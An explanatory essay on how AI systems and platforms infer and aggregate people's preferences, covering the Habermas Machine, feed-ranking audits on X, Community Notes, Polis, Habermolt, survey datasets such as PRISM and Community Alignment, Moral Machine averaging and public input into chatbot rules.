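During the discussion, the distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 points with the chatbot, 0.45 after reflecting alone and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues don't report whether these figures differ by more than chance. The video result is still relevant to the Habermas Machine, because people in those groups moved closer together without AI help when they could talk to each other, which Tessler and colleagues' control groups couldn't do.

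In the reflection study, participants had to infer their opponents' reasons themselves. Before the discussion, those who had used the chatbot reported a better understanding of those reasons than the other two groups did, though the effects were small. The study didn't check whether that understanding was accurate. Negotiators often misjudge what the other side wants, so such an exercise may make someone more sympathetic to a view that nobody in the group holds.

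### Does agreement show shared reasoning?

One objection to these experiments is that people can approve of a statement, or discuss it politely, without having reasoned together. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues that common measures of discussion quality capture how people talk but not whether they have connected their reasons. The scale that Li and colleagues used is one of his examples.

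Flechtner prefers the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "people need to sleep before work", and rank the possible policies. For each pair of participants, the index compares how similar their ratings are with how similar their rankings are.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's ratings of the considerations correlate at only 0.1, but their rankings of the policies correlate at 0.9. Their score is 1 − 2 × |0.1 − 0.9| = −0.6. They agree on what to do, but for unrelated reasons, so they may not agree on the next decision. If both correlations were −0.4, their score would be 1, the maximum. They would disagree about the policies as much as about the considerations, and each could see where the dispute came from.

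Flechtner's own data come from 1,980 discussions among groups of five language-model agents. The agents' discussions scored about as well as human ones on conduct, but their scores on the index rose only slightly. As with other simulated groups, we can't infer from these results how people would do. Flechtner lists the Habermas Machine among the systems that assume language models can integrate different perspectives, but in that system people supply the opinions and critiques and vote on the result.

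The objection still applies to the human experiments, because neither Tessler and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report this index. The 2024 study found that the more someone endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected the others' initial views. This could mean that a good statement helped them see the others' point, or that agreeable people both endorse statements and go along with groups.

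In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that good deliberation involves more than endorsement, including consistency between people's reasons and preferences. They say the Habermas Machine was deliberately designed to focus on combining people's opinions fairly rather than on the quality of those opinions. They suggest that an AI system could help people learn about an issue and clarify their views before the group meets. Li and colleagues later tested something close to this.

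### Is consensus the right aim?

Volpe made a more basic objection in 2025, which *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises. On Volpe's reading, Habermas thought some consensus had to exist before people could have the right kind of discussion, and didn't think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. A system that searches for the most acceptable wording may therefore produce agreement while taking away people's control over how others understand them.

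Three flatmates might all approve the statement "everyone deserves consideration in the evenings" because Ana reads it as a promise of quiet and Ben reads it as permission to have friends over. The group would record a consensus but have the same argument again within days.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2024. They point out that a group statement can describe several views, and that someone may endorse it as a fair account of an unresolved disagreement. Participants can also object to the first statement, and the evidence on critiques shows that these objections have an effect. This is a good answer to the claim that the system necessarily erases disagreement. But the system selects statements for predicted approval, so it favours an honest account of a dispute only when it predicts that people will approve of it. The 2026 paper warns that seeking endorsement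 from very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

Zaghouani proposes that every statement include a line naming the conflicts that remain. Participants could see which contributions a clause came from and challenge any clause that misrepresented them. These design proposals have not been trialled, but a trial could test them with the measures that Tessler and colleagues already use. An especially useful question is whether a statement that spelled out the remaining conflict would get less approval on the day and lead to fewer arguments later.

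*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues concede in 2026 that private mediation, in which people never meet, gives them little chance to build trust or empathy. They think how much this matters depends on the group's purpose. A group drafting a policy may mainly need a text, while people trying to resolve a conflict may need to trust each other. The researchers also say that without trust, even a policy everyone supports in principle can fail in practice. By this account, the Habermas Machine suits a panel of strangers better than it suits Ana, Ben and Clara.

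### When the system misreads someone

The simulated election is fair only if the predicted ballots are about equally accurate for everyone. Tessler and colleagues compare a bad prediction to a confusing ballot paper, which can give an unjust result even when officials count every vote correctly. In the 2026 paper, they acknowledge that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who naturally write in non-standard English or another language. The same could be true of people who find it hard to put their views into words.

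In a small group, one mistake can change the result. Suppose the system misreads Clara's opinion about weeknight guests and predicts that she would rank a complete ban first and the ten o'clock limit second. The ban now beats both other drafts by two votes to one. Clara gets her second choice instead of her first, but Ben, whose ranking the system predicted correctly, gets his last choice instead of his second.

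The real votes and critiques offer some protection. If the ten o'clock limit is among the statements the flatmates see, they can still choose it, and if it isn't, Clara can ask for it in her critique. But the system also has to interpret her critique, and if it misread her writing the first time, it may do so again.

The overall results can't rule out such errors. The system did about as well with the representative sample as with the online recruits, but an average can hide poor results for a small group. People over 65 were also underrepresented in the training data. Tessler and colleagues call for targeted tests on different parts of the population. Those tests would also have to reach people who don't want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, particularly those already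 sceptical of AI.

Tessler and colleagues suggest several remedies. When the system is unsure about someone, it could consider a range of possible rankings or ask that person a clarifying question. It could also show participants its predictions and let them correct any errors. They note that a better way of counting uncertain ballots can't fully compensate for biased predictions. Letting people correct their own ballots addresses that bias more directly. It would also provide a record of how often the system was wrong about each person, which the published experiments lack, but it would give participants a new way to misreport their preferences.

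## Deployed platforms

The Habermas Machine uses opinions that people write down, but most systems in daily use don't collect such statements. A social media platform infers what its users want mainly from what they click on, and a mistaken inference can affect millions of people at once.

### Inference from engagement

Social media companies sell advertising, so they want people to keep using the platform. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) explains that this goal is too general to determine which post a particular person should see next. The platform's software removes clearly illegal posts, picks candidate posts and ranks them, usually based on predicted engagement (likes, replies, reposts and other reactions).

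Engagement is a kind of revealed preference, meaning one inferred from what someone does rather than from what they say they want (a stated preference). A platform that ranks by engagement in effect applies the noisy-choice model to every reaction and assumes that people react more to what they value more.

Some reactions count for much more than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note that X, formerly Twitter, has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Ana will like a friend's post about a quiet café, and no chance that she will reply. There is no chance that she will like a stranger's rant about people who complain about noise, but a 1% chance that she will reply to tell him he is wrong. If only likes and replies counted,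 the café post would score 0.20 and the rant 27 × 0.01 = 0.27. Ana would see the rant first, although she agrees with none of it.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Researchers had long suspected that ranking posts by engagement promotes hostility. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that posts about political opponents got more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, but they described their results as correlational. People who follow angry accounts will see and share angry posts however the platform ranks them.

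*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of Twitter's ranking from the effect of whom people follow. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. They rated the emotions each tweet expressed and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

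Tweets picked by the ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). These differences are easier to judge from the raw averages, which Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) gave in a preprint with the same title.

| Measure | Most recent tweets | Tweets ranked by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
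| Anger expressed, political tweets (0 to 4) | 1.13 | 1.44 |
| Share of tweets hostile to political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Hostile tweets were a small minority in both feeds, though the ranking raised their share by over a third. The ranking gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted overall, but slightly less when the tweets were political. Participants also reported feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other political side after reading the ranked tweets.

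The comparison is good causal evidence about what the ranking adds to a feed, because both sets of tweets came from the same person's account at the same time. It can't show whether the worse feelings last. Participants also answered questions about every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past much of their feed. The comparison might understate the ranking's influence, since people sometimes follow accounts that the ranking showed them, and those accounts then also appear in the chronological feed.

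### Replacing clicks with stated preferences

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what participants said they wanted. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The feed contained the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets the participant had rated, with ties broken at random.

The simulated feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by participants' political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards participants' own side, but about as much towards the other side. It made no significant difference to how participants felt about either side.

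Stated preferences therefore have their own bias. A person may sincerely want to see fewer attacks on people like themselves but not object to attacks on others. If each side got the feed it asked for, both might be more comfortable without becoming less hostile.

The researchers changed the rule so that, when two tweets had the same score, it favoured the one without hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more content from their own side. The rule no longer relied only on users' preferences, because the researchers had decided that hostility was undesirable.

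These alternative feeds were simulated, so nobody used them. The choice of tweets was also narrow, and the engagement ranking had supplied about half of them. Some participants might have welcomed polite tweets from political opponents if there had been more to choose from.

### Why clicks mislead about values

Epstein and colleagues compared engagement with values more directly. In September and October 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 X users in the United States, chosen to match the country's ethnicity, gender and party balance. A language model trained on human ratings identified which of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring or personal security, each post expressed. They then compared the results with the values participants said they held.

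People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average correlation between how a person ranked the values and how often those accounts expressed them was 0.30. But the correlation between a person's ranking and the values that X's algorithm made more prominent was −0.15. The algorithm promoted posts that expressed tradition and conformity to rules, and demoted posts about caring for others.

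Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. People often reply because they disagree, so a system that treats replies as approval can learn the opposite of what someone values. In the noisy-choice model, such a system assumes a positive β for replies, when the actual β may be close to zero or negative.

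Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and then see more of them. The loop might explain why the mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). However, the engagement data covered only 961 events from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. If that share applies to those events, the finding about replies is based on about 65 replies.

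The party gap may have another explanation. The posts that got the most engagement on X as a whole matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so a ranking that favoured popular posts would produce a similar gap even if nobody replied in anger. The study is correlational, and the researchers say the loop still needs a causal test.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users (4,965 people, according to Nature Asia) to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and made their political opinions more conservative, while switching the other way had little effect.

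Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was turned off. This may explain the asymmetry. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which turned the algorithm off and found no political effects, may have come too late to detect its influence.

Opinions can change without conflict increasing. The experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* found no detectable effect on which party people supported. According to a third-party summary, people's hostility towards the other party didn't change either. This makes it less likely that the bad feelings in the Twitter audit build up over time, at least over seven weeks.

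*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) tested a more targeted change. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or support for undemocratic behaviour. Over ten days of the 2024 presidential campaign, it moved these posts down in some X users' feeds and up in others'. The experiments involved 1,256 people, including randomly assigned control groups.

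People who saw less of this content felt warmer towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more of it felt colder by a similar amount. The effect is small but causal, and it came from only ten days of use. The extension worked without any information about users' values, applying the same definition of hostility to everyone's feed.

The difference between the two experiments may be due to how much each one changed exposure to hostile content. In the Twitter audit, switching from the chronological to the engagement feed raised the share of hostile tweets by only about 3 percentage points, whereas Piccardi and colleagues directly changed the position of such posts.

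Platforms may worry that a calmer feed will hold less of people's attention. Milli and colleagues cite Piccardi and colleagues' finding that moving hostile posts lower in the feed didn't reduce how much people liked and shared posts. But platforms earn from more than likes and shares, so a company would also want to know whether people spent less time on its platform.

### Bridging and Community Notes

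Bridging is a way of ranking content that gives extra weight to approval from people who usually disagree. If 100 people on one side of an argument like a post and everyone on the other side hates it, a bridging system may rank it below a post that 30 people on each side like.

The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system converts these ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, then fits this model to them:

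predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is higher for people who rate generously. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the system infers from patterns in the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. The product of a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint raises the predicted rating when the signs match and lowers it when they differ. The note term is the support that remains after the model has accounted for the other terms.

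Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, every rater term is 0, and raters have a viewpoint of either +1 or −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note term | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Predicted rating from a rater at +1 | 0.2 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.2 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.95 |
| Predicted rating from a rater at −1 | 0.2 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.2 + 0.30 − 0.45 = 0.05 |

If nine out of ten raters are at +1, Note B has a higher average rating (0.86) than Note A (0.78). But the system uses the note term to decide which notes to show. In the basic version of the model, a note needs a term of about 0.4 to appear under the post, so only Note A appears.

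The system fits the model by finding terms that reproduce the ratings while penalising large values, with a heavier penalty on note terms than on viewpoints. When viewpoint can explain a note's popularity, the fit therefore tends to account for it through viewpoint rather than the note term, so a high note term usually requires support from both sides.

The model infers only where each person falls on a single line, not why they are there, much as driving software represents a driver by a single angle. This is enough to detect agreement across a divide if the line captures the divide that matters, but it may miss a disagreement that cuts across the usual camps.

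The evidence that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts is fairly good. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik and colleagues, 2022), which uses the programme's original name, reported that people who saw the selected notes on Twitter were less likely to share the posts than people who didn't. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't, and estimated that a note cut later reposts and likes by nearly half. This study was not a randomised experiment, so its estimate depends on how well the comparison posts matched those with notes.

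The reduction was much smaller over a post's whole life, because a note often appears after most of the sharing has happened. Coverage is also low, with only around one in ten proposed notes getting enough support to appear. The requirement for agreement makes support hardest to get on the most divisive subjects. An accurate note can fail because one side doesn't like what it says.

In 2025, X began a pilot that lets AI programs write Community Notes, while people continue to rate them. The programs can write far more notes than volunteers can, which could improve coverage and speed. But if they write too many, each note could get too few ratings. A program that learned from past ratings might also get better at sounding fair to both sides without becoming more accurate.

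Most of this research measures sharing, likes and trust in the notes. These outcomes provide little evidence about whether people with opposing views become less hostile to one another.

### Polis and Taiwan

Polis is a platform for public consultations where participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They can't reply to each other, which removes one common way for online discussions to turn into fights. The software represents each person's votes as a list of numbers, reduces each list to a position on a two-dimensional map, and groups people who are close together.

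Participants can then see which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them. One of Polis's measures of support across groups multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 90% of an 80-member group and 10% of a 20-member group agree with a statement. It has 74% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement that 65% of each group supports scores 0.42. As with the Nash product, strong support from one group can't easily make up for very weak support from another.

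*Habermolt* contrasts Polis, which maps a group's disagreement, with the Habermas Machine, which produces a single statement for the group to endorse. Polis doesn't infer the values behind the votes, so it groups together people who vote the same way for different reasons.

The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan, where the public consultation process vTaiwan applied it to a dispute over Uber in 2015. Participants split into groups broadly for and against the company. *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (Horton, 2018) describes how people then competed to write statements that both groups would support. About 95% of participants agreed with one statement, which called on the government to push the taxi industry to match Uber's quality of service.

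The government later adopted rules that drew on the points of agreement, which shows that such a consultation can influence policy. But the case doesn't show that Polis reduced the conflict, because there was no similar dispute without Polis for comparison, and the process also included meetings with officials, taxi drivers and Uber. The dispute also outlasted the consultation. Uber suspended its service in Taiwan for about two months in early 2017 after the authorities raised its fines. Participants chose to take part, so their agreement may not have extended to everyone affected.

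### Habermolt's AI representatives

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents take part in discussions for their users, whereas Polis and the Habermas Machine need people to take part themselves. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. At intervals the user sets, it looks for open discussions and joins those it judges it has enough information about. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The platform chooses the winning statement using the Schulze voting method, as the Habermas Machine does, and recalculates the result whenever someone joins or makes a change.

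By the time of the 2026 paper, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The agents often seem to express a language model's usual opinion more than their user's. On a measure of textual similarity where 1 means identical in direction, opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those written after the agent had interviewed the user about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. This evidence is only suggestive, because just 33 opinions were based on topic interviews and people who agree naturally sound alike.

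Longer memories didn't seem to make agents' opinions more distinctive. If anything, agents that knew more about their users wrote opinions slightly more like everyone else's. A user who spent an hour describing her views might therefore get opinions no more distinctive than those written for someone who had provided only a paragraph.

The developers also compared the winning statements from ten discussions with statements from nine other methods. Two language models rated how well each statement represented the agents and how specific it was as a proposal. Habermolt's method scored best on representation. It beat a simple summary in 62% of comparisons under one judge and 93% under the other. But both judges gave its statements low scores for specificity, 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5.

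*Habermolt* concludes that there is a trade-off between being representative and being specific, but the two judges disagreed about this. A language model told to be specific wrote the most concrete statements. On representation, one judge preferred these statements to the simple summary only 26% of the time, while the other preferred them 87% of the time and so found little conflict between the two aims. No users took part in this test, although only they could say whether a statement represented them.

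Users can correct their agents, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Even when a correction updates the agent's memory, it doesn't change what the agent has already said in similar discussions. Someone with a busy agent could have dozens of wrong opinions on record and would have to find and fix each one.

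The paper reports no outcome data on conflict, such as whether users became less divided, accepted the winning statements or acted on them. It also notes that users may miss one of the main benefits of deliberation, the chance to change their minds when they hear each other's reasons. If Ana's and Ben's agents agree about guests while Ana and Ben are asleep, neither person learns anything about the other.

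### Mediator.ai and the Nash product

Mediator.ai, which appeared in 2026, is closer to the mediator Ana and Ben would need. It estimates each party's utilities from comparisons between possible agreements, then looks for the agreement with the highest Nash product.

The two parts fit together well in one respect, because comparisons don't put Ana's and Ben's points on a common scale and the Nash product doesn't require one.

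But it does depend on how each person would fare without a deal, and comparing agreements with each other doesn't reveal this. Suppose agreement P would gain Ana 2 points and Ben 6, while agreement Q would gain Ana 5 and Ben 3. The products of their gains are 12 and 15, so the system should pick Q. If it thinks Ana's life without a deal is 5 points worse than it really is, it will calculate her gains as 7 and 10. The products are then 42 and 30, so the system picks P, which is worse for her. A system like this therefore has to ask people to compare agreements with walking away, and people have a reason to exaggerate how willing they are to walk away.

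There appear to be no published data on how accurately Mediator.ai estimates people's utilities, how often they accept its proposals, or whether the agreements last.

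## Surveys and public consultations

Developers of a chatbot with millions of users can't question everyone, as Mediator.ai can in a dispute, so they question a sample of people and apply what they learn to everyone else. The sample can be very small. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons between chatbot answers in one well-known public dataset. Even if a developer infers those people's values perfectly, the resulting system may suit other users badly.

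### How much people disagree about chatbots

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 online workers born in 75 countries. Some belonged to samples matched to the UK and US censuses by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held about six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something people around them would argue about. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message, and participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

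In the survey, nearly everyone wanted chatbots to be factual, fluent and helpful, and the average importance rating for each was between 86 and 89 out of 100. Respondents disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should share their values. The average rating for that was 54, and answers were spread across the scale.

People also disagreed about which model was best. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite of the four they saw, well above the 25% expected from random choice, but most people still preferred another model.

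Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer who asks a small panel to pick a model and gives that model to everyone. Larger panels generally made better choices. Models chosen by panels of 100 white Americans seemed to suit the whole US sample slightly better than models chosen by representative panels, but they left non-white participants worse off. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the all-white panels and missed this harm.

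The preferences participants stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular replies. The researchers think the conversations, the models or the design of the task may partly explain this. Still, a developer could draw different conclusions from the survey than from the ratings, as happened with stated preferences and clicks on Twitter.

PRISM's participants all spoke English and worked on the same online platform, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The dataset's geographic coverage is also narrower than the number of countries suggests, because most regions are represented by only a few countries.

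### Preferences that the options can't reveal

Zhang and colleagues studied a different problem, that people can only choose from the answers they are shown. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked the best of four answers to each of 20 everyday requests to a chatbot. The researchers had selected three of the four answers to represent two opposing values and a balance between them.

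Most of the requests tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first is between traditional values, such as religious belief, and secular-rational ones, such as reason and social change. For example, a traditional reply to someone struggling with a loss might mention the support of their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time. The second is between survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, and self-expression values, which emphasise personal autonomy.

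People in every country differed widely on both contrasts, but when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The researchers calculate that the models matched the preferences of only 41% of people. They counted a person as matched if that person was at least as secular as the least secular model and favoured self-expression at least as much as the model whose answers favoured it least. This includes people who were more secular than any of the models, so the true match may be lower. The models' answers leaned less strongly towards these values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

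This makes some people's values harder to infer. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival one. Someone who wanted a religious reply would usually have to choose among four secular ones. Their choice might show which tone they liked, but not that they wanted religion mentioned. Similarly, a mediator that asked Ana only about chores would never find out how much she cares about quiet.

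When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values in a single response, the share of these sets with an answer expressing traditional values rose to 60%, and the share with one expressing survival values rose to 53%. The models could therefore express these values but rarely did so by default.

The researchers also trained models to favour each of the four values. Models trained on the usual sets of answers did little better than the originals at expressing the chosen value, while those trained on the more varied sets beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. However, GPT-4o, another language model, both picked the preferred answers and judged the results. It matched the researchers' own labels 86% of the time on the first contrast and 78% on the second. The experiment shows that varied options help a system learn a consistent preference,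 but real people are less consistent.

Zhang and colleagues used the varied sets to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons aren't in English, and for 44% of them the person explained their choice. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see whether people disagree about the same answers, while each prompt in PRISM has only one judge. Community Alignment also has more conversations per person, with a median of 26 compared with 6 in PRISM.

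Neither study directly tested whether models predict some groups' values less accurately than others'. Zhang and colleagues' results give a reason to expect that they do, because a system will learn least about people whose preferred answers it rarely offers. Researchers could test this with Zhang and colleagues' dataset by hiding some of each person's choices, having a model predict them, and comparing its accuracy across groups.

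### What averaging does to a minority

Including a minority in the sample doesn't guarantee it much influence. The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should sacrifice. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18 million of these choices, made by 1.3 million people. Its method estimates how much weight each person gives to features of the dilemma, such as the number of people who would die. It then averages everyone's weights into one set that the car could follow.

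Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, calculate how well a minority does under this method. Their model divides the population into two groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights. We can picture each group's weights as an arrow. Only its direction matters, because doubling every weight wouldn't change any decision. The groups disagree about half of all dilemmas if their arrows are at right angles, and about all of them if the arrows point in opposite directions.

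The average is an arrow between the two groups' arrows. The minority's share of the disputed cases is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. If the minority is 30% of the population and the groups' arrows are at right angles, the average lies arctan(0.3/0.7) = 23.2° from the majority's arrow, so the minority gets its way in 23.2/90 = 26% of disputes.

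| Minority's share of the population | Disputes it wins if the groups disagree on a third of dilemmas | If they disagree on half | If they disagree on five sixths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 16% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 26% | 13% |
| 40% | 39% | 37% | 26% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and it loses most when the groups disagree most. When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's arrow hardly turns the majority's and mostly shortens it, which doesn't affect the car's decisions.

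All this assumes that people answer honestly. If the minority exaggerates to pull the average towards itself, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction just enough to cancel this out. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever there is a stable outcome in which each group reports one fixed set of weights, the majority wins every dispute. With a 30% minority, such an outcome exists unless the groups disagree about more than roughly 86% of dilemmas. Visitors to a website probably couldn't coordinate like this or know what everyone else had answered, but organised groups in a public consultation might be able to.

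The obvious alternatives have problems too. Taking the median of each weight would remove the reason to exaggerate, as it did for the flatmates, but the majority would win every dispute even if everyone was honest. Picking one person at random and following their weights would give a 30% minority a 30% chance of deciding the car's behaviour, and nobody would gain by lying. However, many people would object to settling who dies in a crash by lottery.

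A minority can get its share more easily when a decision can be divided. The Method of Equal Shares, a rule for public budgets, gives every voter an equal share of the money and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. If Ana, Ben and Clara had €300 to spend on the flat, Ana and Ben could outvote Clara but couldn't spend her €100. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) extends this idea to values. A committee of citizens defines the kinds of impact that matter, and each kind is given a virtual budget alongside the voters' budgets. Afterwards, a receipt for each voter's and each value's budget shows what it paid for.

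### A food charity's algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff decided where each donation went, often based on convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to share the work and distribute the food more fairly.

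For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping stakeholders with conflicting interests build an algorithm to decide where donated food should go. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but may leave out people who need it more. Sending it to the neediest means longer drives and more work for the staff who have to find volunteers.

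The study started with 23 participants from four groups: donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and the charity's staff. All but one were white, and 15 completed every individual session. The people who eat the food didn't take part. The researchers reasoned that these people had no experience of how deliveries worked, and the charity didn't have their contact details. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

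Each participant built a model of their own judgement in two ways. First, they answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since their last donation. A program used a noisy-choice model, much like Bradley-Terry, to infer the weight the participant gave each feature. Second, participants wrote their own scoring rules for the same features.

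The researchers then tested both models on 50 new questions. *WeBuildAI* reports accuracy for 14 participants. On average, the inferred models predicted 83% of their answers and the written rules predicted 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. The inferred models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%, so even with this much effort, they predicted some people's answers poorly.

Participants looked at how each model worked and chose the one that would represent them. Ten chose the inferred model and five chose their own rules. One of the five chose his rules even though they predicted only 76% of his answers, while the inferred model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case decisions, and he didn't trust his own answers to the comparisons.

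The process also changed what some people thought. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When she had to write a rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter, then tested this view on new comparisons. The final model of her values partly reflected views she formed during the study, which a single round of questions at the start would have missed.

For each donation, each participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. The researchers averaged the participants' proposals, which gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the votes. Even most donors thought donors should have the least say, because their role ends when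 the food leaves the building.

The algorithm showed a staff member the twelve highest-ranked organisations, with an explanation of how each group had ranked them, and the staff member made the final choice.

In tests on past donations, Lee and colleagues found that the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants trusted it and thought it was fair, even though they knew it was a compromise, and they became more sympathetic to the charity's difficulties. This is encouraging, but people who have spent hours building something may be inclined to approve of it, and the study had no comparison group that received the same algorithm without helping to design it.

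The stakeholders also had a lot in common from the start, since all of them wanted surplus food to reach people who needed it. The study didn't measure whether organisations complained less about deliveries or whether volunteers turned down fewer long drives.

### Public input into chatbots' rules

AI companies have run larger consultations on how their chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Such a constitution is a list of principles that a language model uses during training to criticise and compare its own answers.

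The project, called Collective Constitutional AI, used Polis to collect the principles. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Their votes divided them into two groups, although the groups agreed about most statements. The organisers kept statements with strong support in both groups, combined similar ones and turned them into principles. About half of the resulting ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution.

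Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. It reported that the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in nine categories, such as age and disability, and was about as helpful and capable as the other model. The tests didn't measure whether participants thought the model's behaviour reflected their wishes.

The organisers dealt with disagreement mainly by leaving out contested proposals. For example, participants proposed that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and also that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither proposal had enough support in both groups to become a principle. The chatbot will still have to answer questions about taxes or vaccination, where the two aims can clash, and its answers will depend on its other principles and the rest of its training, which the participants didn't vote on.

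In 2025, OpenAI published a similar exercise called collective alignment. It asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank chatbot answers to contentious questions and explain their rankings. It then compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that people mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, the company drafted possible changes, then adopted some and postponed or rejected others. For example, it rejected a request to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences because it feared large-scale political targeting.

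People's rankings and explanations therefore helped OpenAI find disagreements, but its staff settled them. There may be good reasons to overrule the public on a particular point, and OpenAI helpfully said where it had done so, but participants had no vote on whether their proposals were rejected.

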